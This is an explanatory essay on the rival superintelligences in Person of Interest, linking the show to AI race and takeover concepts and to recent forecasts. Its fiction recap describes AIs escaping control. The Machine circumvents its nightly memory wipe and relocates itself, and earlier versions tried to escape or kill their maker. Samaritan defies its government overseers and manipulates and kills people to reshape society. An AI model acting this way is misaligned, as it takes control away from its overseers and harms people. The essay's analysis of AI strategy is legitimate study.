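# The war between the Machine and Samaritan in Person of Interest, and what it shows about rival superintelligences

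## The two systems and the course of their war

*Person of Interest* is an American science fiction crime drama that ran on CBS from 22 September 2011 to 21 June 2016, for 103 episodes in five seasons. Jonathan Nolan created it and ran it with Greg Plageman. It began as a crime-of-the-week series about a surveillance computer that predicts murders, and became the story of a war between two superintelligences, AIs far better than any human at nearly all mental tasks. The characters call them ASIs, for artificial superintelligences. The older one, the Machine, works under limits its maker set, while its rival, Samaritan, comes online without them.

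The war begins with Samaritan's activation in the season 3 finale, "Deus Ex Machina", which aired on 13 May 2014, and ends in the series finale, "return 0", which aired on 21 June 2016. It spans 36 episodes and a little over two years of television. Within the story, Samaritan operates for only nineteen months, from 16 April 2014 to 17 November 2015, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Samaritan*, a fan-written article that cites an episode for nearly every statement.

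### Premise and characters

Nolan had the idea while writing *The Dark Knight*, in which Batman hunts the Joker with a surveillance system built on mobile phones. He recalled in Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) that such a system would need neural networks to make sense of the data, and that the Batman films had no room to go into it.

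In the series, US government agencies collect far more calls, emails and camera footage after the attacks of 11 September 2001 than people can review. Harold Finch, a reclusive billionaire programmer, builds the Machine to analyze it all and find terrorists before they act. He and his partner Nathan Ingram sell it to the government for one dollar.

The Machine also foresees ordinary murders. The government wants only the terrorist cases, which the show calls relevant, so Finch has the Machine delete the "irrelevant" ones every night at midnight. Ingram cannot accept this and secretly builds a back door to the irrelevant list. After a bombing kills Ingram, Finch discovers that the Machine had classed his friend as irrelevant. He starts using the back door and looks for someone who can do the physical work of saving people.

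Finch hires John Reese, a former Special Forces soldier and CIA operative, and others join them over the following seasons. Lionel Fusco is a New York detective with a corrupt past, whom Reese at first forces into helping. Sameen Shaw used to kill terrorists for a secret Army unit, acting on the Machine's numbers without knowing where they came from. Root, a hacker, believes in the Machine much as other people believe in God, and it picks her as its "analog interface", the person it speaks to directly. John Greer, a former MI6 officer who runs the private intelligence firm Decima Technologies, opposes them. Senator Ross Garrison, who oversees the government's surveillance program, lets Greer have its data.

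### Two designs for the same job

Both systems take in much the same data. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine* lists video footage, phone calls, GPS positions, electronic payments, emails and social media, along with the databases of foreign bodies such as Interpol and of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Smithsonian Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*, published while the show was still on the air, notes that the Machine watches through phone networks, satellites and cameras that people already use. For Samaritan, Greer needs the government feeds, the live stream of data that US agencies gather from such sources. Once it has them, Samaritan also adds medical records, reading and viewing habits, friendships and favourite apps to its profile of each person.

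The output is very different. The Machine gives little more than a Social Security number, the nine-digit identifier that the US government issues to its citizens. In a relevant case, it slips the number into an FBI or NSA report, where most readers take it for ordinary intelligence. In an irrelevant case, it calls a payphone and gives Finch coded book titles and authors' initials, and the library classification numbers of those books combine into the Social Security number. The person it identifies will soon be involved in a killing, as either the victim or the killer, and somebody has to investigate to find out which. Officials cannot ask the Machine where a certain person is, because Finch built it as a black box.

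Samaritan gives its operators far more information. Its display on a suspect shows the person's name, latitude and longitude, phone identifier, its observations and conclusions, and a recommended course of action. It sorts people into threats, who work against its aims; deviants, who stray from social norms; and assets, who work for it. TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Reflect on the Drama's Journey* calls it "an open system from the start". Open here means an operator can question it and aim it at a chosen target. In a trial run before the war, Greer aims it at Finch.

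Control of each system changes as the series goes on. Finch at first wants nobody to command the Machine, himself included. He allows no remote access because he fears a hacker could use it to take control, so anyone who wants to alter the code must be at the hardware. The one exception is a cyberattack bad enough to force a full restart, after which the Machine rings a payphone and gives whoever answers complete access for 24 hours. Out of the same caution, Finch has the Machine erase its memory and the irrelevant list at midnight. It comes back 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the relevant numbers. In a flashback in "B.S.O.D.", Finch tells Ingram that a Machine able to grow beyond its code would be an existential risk. The two men wrote 43 versions, and according to Person of Interest Wiki, one learned to care about people while the rest tried to escape, to kill Finch or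 to kill one another.

Several of these restrictions fail before the war starts. The Machine sets up a company under a false human name and pays the staff to retype its memories, which undoes the nightly wipe. A virus that Decima plants in season 2 forces the restart, and the Machine then moves itself out of its government site and into boxes on the US power grid. The wiki leaves open how many of Finch's restrictions remain after that. The Machine still behaves as he taught it to, protecting human life and leaving people to make their own choices.

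In a 2016 A.V. Club interview, *exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*, Plageman said that Finch "put a limiter on The Machine" because he was never comfortable with the idea that people could control something more intelligent than themselves. Root keeps asking Finch to remove it, and he gradually gives in. When he rebuilds the Machine in season 5, he lets it keep its memories and answer the team's questions. He later closes the system again, and doesn't let it fight until Root's death persuades him to.

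Arthur Claypool, an old classmate of Finch's, began Samaritan at the NSA as a competing project, which the government dropped once it knew that the Machine would work. Claypool's design could take orders, but Greer doesn't want to give any. When Samaritan is activated and asks for his commands, Greer answers that it is "quite the other way around" and asks what its commands are for him, as quoted in Person of Interest Wiki's *Deus Ex Machina*. From then on Samaritan follows two standing mandates, to eliminate threats to US national security and to its own survival, and interprets both loosely. It also has goals that fall under neither. US officials who think they are in charge learn that they aren't. In "Control-Alt-Delete", Samaritan refuses to give the contents of a terrorism suspect's laptop to the head of the government's side of the program, a woman whom the show names only as Control.

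For most of the war, then, neither system takes orders in the ordinary sense, and they differ in what each will do unasked. In "QSO" the Machine leaves a radio host free to stay in the job that has put him in danger. In "Prophets" Samaritan wants a particular man dead, so it arranges for a mentally unstable stranger to lose his job. The stranger breaks down and goes on a killing spree, and the target dies as what looks like a random victim. In io9's *Forget Skynet*, Plageman said the Machine might also be able to crash a stock market or stop crime for a day, as Samaritan does, but Finch had not coded it for that sort of thing and it might think better of it. Near the end, Samaritan tells Finch that it wants to reshape the world so that humanity runs as efficiently as possible. It kills people who get in the way of that goal, but it does not aim to exterminate or enslave humanity.

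### Turning points

The dates are those of the first US broadcast.

| First aired | Episode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2014 | "Deus Ex Machina" | Samaritan comes online with the government feeds, but seven altered servers hide Finch's team from it. |
| 21 October 2014 | "Prophets" | Samaritan rigs the election for governor of New York. |
| 16 December 2014 | "The Cold War" | The two systems talk through human stand-ins and part as enemies. |
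| 6 January 2015 | "If-Then-Else" | The team goes to halt a stock market crash that Samaritan engineered, and loses Shaw. |
| 28 April 2015 | "Asylum" | The Machine gives up its location in exchange for the lives of Finch and Root. |
| 5 May 2015 | "YHWH" | Samaritan attacks the Machine through the power grid; the team saves its core code in a briefcase. |
| 3 May 2016 | "B.S.O.D." | Finch rebuilds the Machine on 300 stolen PlayStation 3 consoles. |
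| 31 May 2016 | "The Day the World Went Away" | A Samaritan agent kills Root, and Finch abandons his rules. |
| 14 June 2016 | ".exe" | Finch releases ICE-9, a stolen military computer virus, inside NSA headquarters. |
| 21 June 2016 | "return 0" | Reese dies getting a copy of the Machine to a satellite, where it destroys Samaritan's last copy. |
| 21 June 2016 | "return 0" | A week later in the story, that copy returns to Earth and telephones Shaw. |

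The Machine is at its lowest point when all that remains of it is in a briefcase. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), about the season 4 finale, Nolan compared the briefcase's contents to a strand of DNA that the team would have to grow back into an organism, and asked whether it would be the same Machine afterwards. The rebuilt Machine is not the same at first. In "SNAFU" it has lost its sense of time, relives Finch's early attempts to shut it down as if they were happening now, and treats its own team as a threat.

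The story goes from the Machine's rebuilding to Samaritan's end in seven weeks of broadcasts, partly because CBS ordered only 13 episodes for the last season, compared with 22 or 23 for earlier ones. Plageman admitted to The A.V. Club that there was more story to tell, though he found the shorter run freeing. The quick finish should therefore not be taken as the writers' considered view of how long such a war would last.

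### Why the creators wanted two AIs

On 13 January 2015, the day "Control-Alt-Delete" aired, Nolan told io9 that life on Earth began as an explosion of different forms, and that he saw no reason for AI to be otherwise. He was disagreeing with a popular idea of the Singularity, the supposed moment when AI overtakes human intelligence and changes everything. People take the word to mean "a single Singularity", he said, with AI arriving as one thing in one dramatic event.

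He had argued this at more length just after the season 3 finale, in io9's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*. He said that new life forms seldom converge, and that the internet already held viruses, bugs and worms, which he likened to single-celled organisms. At some point, by design or by accident, they would combine into something people would recognise as artificial intelligence. Several such organisms would then compete for a time, short or very long, and use human beings against one another. In "Deus Ex Machina" Greer predicts much the same, a "pantheon of super-intelligent beings" within twenty years.

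Nolan's comparison with biology gives some reason to expect several AIs to appear. It gives much less reason to expect them to stay evenly matched, because species also drive one another out, and software can copy itself or attack a rival far faster than an animal can spread. Nolan seems to have thought about this. When the conversation turned to later AIs, he said that Samaritan might be very interested in "strangling its rivals in the cradle", or else in cultivating them. The series had already shown Samaritan eliminating a possible competitor in surveillance in "Nautilus", where it uses an online puzzle to steer a young mathematician into exposing the crimes of a private military firm.

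Plageman told io9 that people were debating whether an AI that emerged would have any moral sense or sympathy for the human race, and that nobody knew the answer. So the writers created two AIs, he said, one moral and one that might not be, and put the second in control. The story somewhat resembles an experiment, with two systems built for the same purpose by people with very different views. It has an obvious flaw as an experiment, because the writers also gave the second system more money, people and computing power.

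Neither man wanted a simple contest between good and evil. Nolan told io9 in 2014 that the question for season 4 would be whether Samaritan could develop a conscience. Two years later he told The A.V. Club that he liked villains with a point of view and a plan, and that the people who work for Samaritan believe much of what it stands for.

Nolan and Plageman also talked to people who worked on AI. They recorded a discussion with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which TheaterByte lists among the extras on the season 3 discs as "The Future of A.I." In a short blog post, *Person of Interest DVD*, Omohundro (2014) described the third and fourth seasons as dealing with what happens when intelligent systems develop agency, the capacity to act on aims of their own, and come into conflict. Nolan told Semafor that he had sought out Elon Musk and two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis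 and Mustafa Suleyman, and he credited them and his writers with the show's technical detail. Such advice makes a plot better informed, but the plot is still not evidence of what real systems would do.

### Terms from AI strategy

Researchers who study rivalry between AIs borrow the term *first-mover advantage* from business. It means the benefit of reaching a capability, or of being free to use it, before a rival. Being free to use a capability can matter more than having it. The Machine goes into service in February 2005, nine years before Samaritan, but Samaritan is the first to use such powers without restraint.

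A first mover's lead may be small or temporary. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world, whether or not the holder does so. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the advantage can come from technology or any other source of strength. It is relative to the opposition. EA Forum (2020) notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The threshold is also very high. An AI that wiped out most of humanity but perished in the attempt would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

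A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Bostrom also imagined a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice in daily life. Nolan told io9 that he liked to play a similar game with the show, asking, "What if it already happened?"

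A decisive strategic advantage would often lead to a singleton, since an agent far enough ahead could stop everyone else from catching up. But that agent might choose not to use its lead. A singleton can also form without a conqueror, for instance if every advanced society comes to accept the same basic values.

In a *multipolar scenario*, such as Greer's pantheon, several powerful AIs, or their owners, exist together and none dominates. Nolan, reasoning from natural selection, expected many AIs to exist at once, though he allowed that this stage might be short. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the long growth of human organisation, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and he expected better surveillance and AI to help this trend along, though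 cryptography might hinder it. Both could be right, if several AIs compete until one of them wins.

It would then matter a great deal which system it was. A state that ruins itself can fall behind its neighbours, lose its people to them or learn from their example. Bostrom observed that none of these checks would work on a bad singleton, because it has no neighbours. The Machine makes a similar point in ".exe", when Finch is wondering whether he should have built it. It tells him that Samaritan would have come into being anyway, and that nothing would have opposed it.

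## How Samaritan got its head start

The Machine may be right that Samaritan would have come into being anyway, but Greer has to work hard to get it running. Over the second half of season 3, he obtains an abandoned project's code and a chip fast enough to run it, secures the help of a congressman and a senator, and finally gets an excuse to activate the system.

### From Claypool's tapes to a working system

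On 24 February 2005, the day the Machine went into service, Arthur Claypool forced the unfinished Samaritan to delete parts of its own code. Its evolutionary algorithms, which try out changes and keep the ones that work, repaired the damage in ten hours. After 360,000 iterations he had a true AI, according to the Person of Interest Wiki, but could run it for only 30 seconds because no chip was fast enough yet. The next day, officials came to destroy the work on the pretext of protecting civil liberties.

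Claypool secretly kept two backup tapes in a safe deposit box. In "Aletheia", Finch persuades him to destroy them before anyone can misuse the code, but the tapes they destroy are replicas. A woman posing as the bank manager has already swapped out the real tapes. She delivers them to Greer, who shoots her.

Decima takes two more episodes to get the hardware. In "Root Path (/)" it gets an experimental supercomputing chip out of an NSA laboratory, though the Machine has sent Root to stop it. "Allegiance" reveals that Decima also took six generators that vanished from a shipment in Iraq, and that it plans to power Samaritan with them. Claypool's code had lacked a suitable chip for nine years, and Samaritan is running within weeks of Decima getting one.

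Greer also needs the government to want a new system. Vigilance, a violent anti-surveillance group led by Peter Collier, creates that demand in "Most Likely To...". It steals classified documents about Northern Lights, the secret program behind the Machine, and publishes them worldwide. Garrison denies everything in public and orders Control to shut the program down. This leaves the government without a surveillance AI, so Greer can offer it Samaritan.

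### The McCourt decision

In "Death Benefit" the Machine sends Finch the number of Roger McCourt, an Illinois congressman who chairs the House Rules Committee. Reese poses as a Secret Service agent to guard him and gets into a gunfight with Decima's men, who turn out to be guarding him too. Decima has been giving McCourt insider stock tips, and in exchange he has agreed to rush through the surveillance legislation it wants. Nobody threatens him except Reese and Finch. Reese eventually concludes that the Machine wants them to kill McCourt.

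Finch first tries to bribe McCourt. McCourt refuses, because he distrusts the government and thinks people will be glad of the protection once the scandal dies down. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the team then argues over whether to kill him. Finch says that he didn't build the Machine to kill, and that McCourt is corrupt but no terrorist. Reese answers that the government has been using the Machine's information to kill people all along, and that the team's earlier failures to act cost lives, including that of their friend Joss Carter, a police detective. Shaw likes saving lives and thinks trusting the Machine is the best way to keep doing it. Reese draws his gun and approaches McCourt but doesn't shoot. McCourt later calls Garrison to promise that the Samaritan bill will get through his committee.

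In the season finale, Root tells the others that any chance of stopping Samaritan "ended when we didn't kill the congressman" (quoted in Person of Interest Wiki). The plot only partly supports her. McCourt helps the bill along, but Garrison's colleagues are still unwilling, and a bombing that Greer arranges separately is what finally persuades Garrison. With McCourt dead, Greer could have bribed someone else or relied on the bomb. But the Machine's forecasts are usually good, and Finch himself believes it would ask for a death only to save a great many lives.

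The Machine's restricted output makes the choice harder. It was already talking to Root, so it could have sent her with an explanation, but Finch gets only a number. He and Reese spend much of the episode protecting the man, and they never learn how likely his death is to stop Samaritan or whether something less drastic would work. Anyone who wants to stop a dangerous system early is in a similar position, because a single lost vote might stop the system before it runs, but at that point the harm is still only a prediction.

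### The trial run and the bombing

Greer asks Garrison for 24 hours of the NSA's New York feeds and promises to deliver a terrorist in return. He then tells his technician, Virgil, to find Harold Finch. Four hours into the test, Samaritan has located several dozen terrorists, but not Finch. Virgil suggests switching on Samaritan's cognitive functions, but Greer replies that they don't yet have the hardware, so at this stage Samaritan can only watch and follow.

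During its temporary access to the government's feeds, Samaritan finds Grace Hendricks, Finch's former fiancée, who thinks he is dead. Decima's men seize her, and Finch gives himself up in exchange for her release. According to *Beta*, the Person of Interest Wiki's account of the episode, Samaritan goes offline again as soon as that access ends. Decima's system can draw out a man who has hidden for years, but it is useless without the government's data.

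In "A House Divided", Greer offers the government a permanent deal in which Decima will keep control of Samaritan, pass on whatever the government needs to know, and take the blame if the public finds out. He had earlier assured Garrison that Samaritan, unlike the Machine, would do what the government told it, but in this episode he tells Finch that he has no intention of controlling it at all. Manuel Rivera, an adviser to the President, objects that the President won't risk another surveillance scandal. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Control hands Rivera a file on Vigilance and warns him that the group is planning something big within 24 hours.

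Vigilance then blacks out New York, captures Rivera, Control, Garrison, Greer and Finch, and puts them on trial in front of a camera. In "Deus Ex Machina" Collier shoots Rivera. To save Control, Finch confesses that he built the Machine and testifies that it had stopped 54 terrorist attacks by the time he handed it over. Collier believes the whole world is watching, but the broadcast goes only to Decima, because Greer founded Vigilance himself and recruited Collier through anonymous messages. As Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like* recounts it, Greer had to invent a threat because the Machine did its job so well that the government felt no need for Samaritan.

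Greer's men rescue the prisoners, and a bomb in the building goes off when the power comes back on. The bombing looks like the work of Vigilance, and Garrison gives Greer the feeds.

This time Samaritan starts with its cognitive functions on, and almost at once it picks out the remaining members of Vigilance for the police and Decima's gunmen to shoot. It can predict where a person is going and the route they will take, and it notices when someone departs from a routine. According to Gizmodo's review, the behaviour Samaritan flags as deviant includes watching pornography, downloading pirated films and criticising the government, all of which the Machine would ignore. Finch's team has to abandon its headquarters and live under false names, which Samaritan overlooks because of seven altered servers.

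### Built first, or free to act first

The Machine is nine years older than Samaritan, but it gained much less from those years than it might have because of the nightly deletions, which Finch decided on in 2006. In "A House Divided" he tells Greer that he held the Machine back because it was developing abilities he hadn't foreseen, at an exponential rate, and he worried that by the time he saw a danger it would be too late to stop it.

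Samaritan didn't have better data either. When the government cut its link to the Machine in April 2014, it believed it had shut the system down, but it had only stopped receiving the numbers. The Machine kept finding relevant threats and sent them to Root instead, according to Person of Interest Wiki. During the New York trial, Root reminds Reese and Shaw that "what our Machine sees, Samaritan sees". In January 2015, Nolan described the war to io9 as a contest between two AIs "both networked to the country's most sensitive information". The Machine seems to have lost that access only when Samaritan reduced it to a briefcase in May 2015. After Finch rebuilt it, Root had to tunnel back into the government feeds.

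Samaritan was free to use its information from its first day. Police officers and Decima's agents acted on its conclusions, and nothing in its design stopped it from ordering killings. The Machine could see the same people through the same cameras, but it usually only sent a number to a handful of fugitives.

The nine-year gap is no evidence of how far apart real rivals might be, because the show's writers chose when Samaritan came online. In *PERSON OF INTEREST Season 3 Finale Post-Mortem* (Roffman, 2014), Nolan said that he and Plageman had discussed bringing it online a full season later, but went ahead because they wanted to reach that point in the story.

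### The arithmetic of a lead

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the systems improve. Suppose that a single number measures a system's capability, and that this number doubles every T months. A system that starts at 1 reaches 2^(t/T) after t months. A rival on the same path but L months behind has reached 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between them:

ratio = 2^(L/T)

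The time t has dropped out, so the ratio stays the same for as long as both keep doubling at that pace. For a lead of six months it comes to:

| Doubling time T | Leader's capability relative to the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

A head start gives no advantage if the leader's capability never doubles. T is then infinite, so the exponent is zero and the ratio is 1, however long ago the leader started. The nightly deletions pushed the Machine towards this case. If it had instead doubled its capability every year for nine years from 2005, it would have been 2^9, or 512, times as capable as a newcomer starting at its 2005 level.

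The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader doubles every four months and the follower every three, a six-month lead disappears 18 months after the follower starts. Claypool's design may have improved faster. The Person of Interest Wiki infers that his software was more advanced than the Machine's, since it needed a chip that nobody made until 2014.

Real capability is also hard to express as one number that doubles, and a ratio of 4 isn't enough to predict who would win a fight.

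### How fast AI speeds up AI research

The doubling time may shrink, because AI can help build better AI, which can then help more. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, calls this a potential "runaway loop". The best recent evidence for it comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026.

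METR used an internal index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it until October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

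METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) to estimate AI's effect on the speed of research. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making research about 1.7 times as fast. The group calculates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, its own scenario of a runaway acceleration.

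All the update's contributors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds of its arriving before 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that same month that the forecasts had barely moved. So the change in November rests heavily on a single study, and part of it on METR's guess about the 80%. The forecasters said they had rushed the update and might have made modelling errors.

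If the figure of 1.9 is right and applies to doublings as well as to points on an index, it would shorten a doubling time of 12 months to a little over six. A six-month lead would then give a ratio of 1.9 instead of 1.4. With an initial doubling time of three months, the same speed-up would raise the ratio from 4 to about 14. But METR studied only one company. If its competitors are speeding up just as much, they stay six months behind and the ratio grows as described; otherwise they fall further behind every month.

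Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and answers that can be checked, but much of research doesn't. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to measure how well AI does that kind of research. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the papers' own authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both answers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result suggests that some parts of research could speed up a great deal while others limit overall progress. Epoch AI, a research group, has begun to chart this by dividing the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rating how far AI already automates each one, from 0 to 5.

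### Who skimps on safety in a race

Plageman thought a real race was already under way. In *Person Of Interest's Creators Explain Why A.I. Could Be The New A-Bomb*, Maass quotes him comparing AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and to "the race to get it". This time, he said, the competitors were not only states. Young Silicon Valley billionaires were buying up AI companies, and he said nobody really knew what went on inside them. Nolan had similarly told io9 in May 2014 that Google's Larry Page and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg were competing to build AI.

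Plageman worried about the number of competitors and the secrecy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that is relevant to both. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI, which they all expect to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster.

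A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own alone. The answer depends on what the teams know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(en).
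- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the most risk.
- If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

In each case s stops at 1. The last formula means that a leader skimps when a rival is close behind, and can afford full safety once its lead reaches e. With μ = 1, the model gives these chances of disaster:

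| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Plageman was right to worry about the number of competitors, at least for these values. But when capability matters far more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes a weak and reckless team less likely to win. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to just over 1%.

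Secrecy is safer in this model than he might have expected, since complete ignorance is the safest condition in every column. But the teams choose only once, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and so of agreements to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites later work that supports this, a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep choosing how fast to advance. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is holding back too.

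People in a laboratory race behave partly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and their general attitude to risk made no difference. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move, since people tended to answer an unsafe choice with one of their own. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions of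 the analysis. Both findings came from exploratory analyses after the main predictions had failed, so they need repeating.

Finch and Greer only partly fit the pattern. Finch had a long lead and used it to take precautions, while Greer came from behind and took none. The government had also cut the number of teams to one in 2005 by cancelling Claypool's project, though it missed his tapes. But the model ends when the first AI arrives, and in the series the first AI works as intended and does not prevent a second. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what a disaster is. Greer wants an AI that no human controls, which is close to Finch's idea of a disaster, so a bigger lead or a friendlier rival would not have made Greer more careful.

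## Unequal resources and how the weaker system survived

When Samaritan comes online in April 2014, both systems have access to the same government feeds, but Samaritan has nearly every other resource. The gap widens over the following year until the Machine has no working hardware.

| Resource | Samaritan | The Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The government feeds throughout the war, and whatever its own companies collect | The same feeds until May 2015; afterwards, whatever Root can tunnel into |
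| Computing hardware | Data centres around the world | Boxes on the power grid, then 300 PlayStation 3 consoles and 64 GPU blade servers |
| Money | Technology companies on every continent | Cash that Finch and Root take from gangsters ("Wingman") |
| Field agents | Thousands, plus police and government agents | Five regulars, and some of the people they have helped |
| Legal cover | Secret government approval | False identities, one of them as a police detective |
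| Freedom to kill | Kills anyone who gets in its way | Protects life, though its team sometimes kills |

Samaritan's hardware is hard to count. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the New Jersey data centre in "Deus Ex Machina" holds hundreds of servers and is one of hundreds of such sites. If "hundreds" means at least 200 in both cases, and the sites are similar in size, Samaritan has at least 40,000 servers. The rebuilt Machine has 364 devices, most of them games consoles, so by this estimate Samaritan has more than 100 times as many. Counting devices is a crude way to compare computing power, but a better measure would probably show a wider gap.

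The wiki lists human agents of Samaritan with numbers as high as Asset 1561 and puts the total in the thousands. Samaritan also uses people who have never heard of it. New York's police and the secret Army unit that once employed Shaw go after the people it picks out. In "M.I.A." it runs an entire town in upstate New York as an experiment in human behaviour, and residents who ask too many questions lose their jobs. The Machine's side consists of Finch, Reese, Root, Shaw and Fusco, and it loses Shaw in January 2015.

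Garrison's approval protects Samaritan even after he begins to worry. In "Panopticon" he complains to Greer that Decima no longer exists and that he doesn't know where the data goes. Greer considers having him killed, but Samaritan tells Greer to wait. In "YHWH" Control asks Garrison to cut off Samaritan's feeds and go back to the Machine. He tells her to get a grip on reality, and Greer's men then take her away.

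Samaritan can remove threats more easily because it is free to kill. When a police detective in "B.S.O.D." asks too many questions about a shooting, Samaritan gives him a heart attack through his pacemaker, and the case closes. Finch's team has to use gentler methods, some of which help Samaritan. In "Prophets", a pollster named Simon Lee suspects that the governor's election was rigged, so Samaritan targets him for death. Finch and Shaw save him by forging data to convince him that his own forecast was wrong, and he stops looking into the fraud.

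### How one resource supplied the next

The rigged election brings Samaritan money and a way to collect more data. The new governor gives $12 million in public funds to a nonprofit that plans to hand every student in New York a tablet. Finch and Root believe the tablets run Samaritan's software, and in "Honor Among Thieves" they plant a virus that ends up destroying the nonprofit's building. If they had failed, Samaritan could have watched and influenced the students through the tablets.

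Samaritan finds many of its recruits through a puzzle game that it holds every 27 days in a different city. Claire Mahoney, the young mathematician in "Nautilus", completes the game and becomes an asset. In "Q&A" she offers Finch what she says is stolen Samaritan code, then takes him at gunpoint to a school that Samaritan runs. Root rescues him, but Claire escapes with his laptop and gives it to Greer. The next day Greer attends a board meeting at Fetch and Retrieve, a software company whose app can identify users with depression, debts or gambling problems. Samaritan has used data to find a recruit and used the recruit to get into a rival's computer, and Greer's seat in the boardroom may bring it more data.

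Recruits are also disposable. The terrorism suspect in "Control-Alt-Delete" is another winner of the game, who wrote software for an anonymous company. The government's agents hunt him into Canada, where Control kills him.

By season 5, Samaritan is collecting data from people's bodies. In "Reassortment" it engineers a deadly flu outbreak at a hospital. The team finds a cure, but public health authorities then require everyone to be vaccinated, which will give Samaritan everyone's DNA.

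The Machine has a cycle of its own that works one person at a time. It finds people in danger, the team saves them, and some of them later help in return. In "Synecdoche" three people from old cases turn out to be working for the Machine and help stop an assassin from killing the President. But people the team has helped don't always return the help. The team had protected Claire too, and in "B.S.O.D." Bela Durchenko, a hacker whose life Root once saved, betrays Root to Samaritan.

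A shortage of people also hurts the team badly. In "SNAFU" the newly rebuilt Machine produces 30 numbers at once, most of them false alarms. One belongs to Jeffrey Blackwell, an ex-convict. The team finds nothing against him and moves on. A Samaritan recruiter then gives him a job, and eight episodes later he shoots Root.

### Seven servers and seven identities

The team could not match Samaritan's resources, so it had to stay out of Samaritan's sight. Root prepares the blind spot before Samaritan is fully running:

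1. After Greer's trial run in "Beta", when Samaritan has lost its temporary access to the feeds, Root steals seven of its servers.
2. Three hackers who work with her, Daniel Casey, Jason Greenfield and Daizo, alter the servers. Each one now forces Samaritan to ignore one invented identity.
3. Root and Shaw install the servers in the New Jersey data centre during the blackout in "Deus Ex Machina".
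4. The three hackers, Root, Shaw, Finch and Reese take up the seven identities, and Samaritan classes them as irrelevant.

Samaritan can still see each of the seven, but it mistakes them for people of no interest, such as a professor walking to work. In a speech quoted by Person of Interest Wiki, Root says that "the only way to disappear is to appear". The servers protect an identity, but Samaritan can still notice when someone departs from a routine or gives off the wrong physical signs, so each of the seven has to behave as their assumed identity would.

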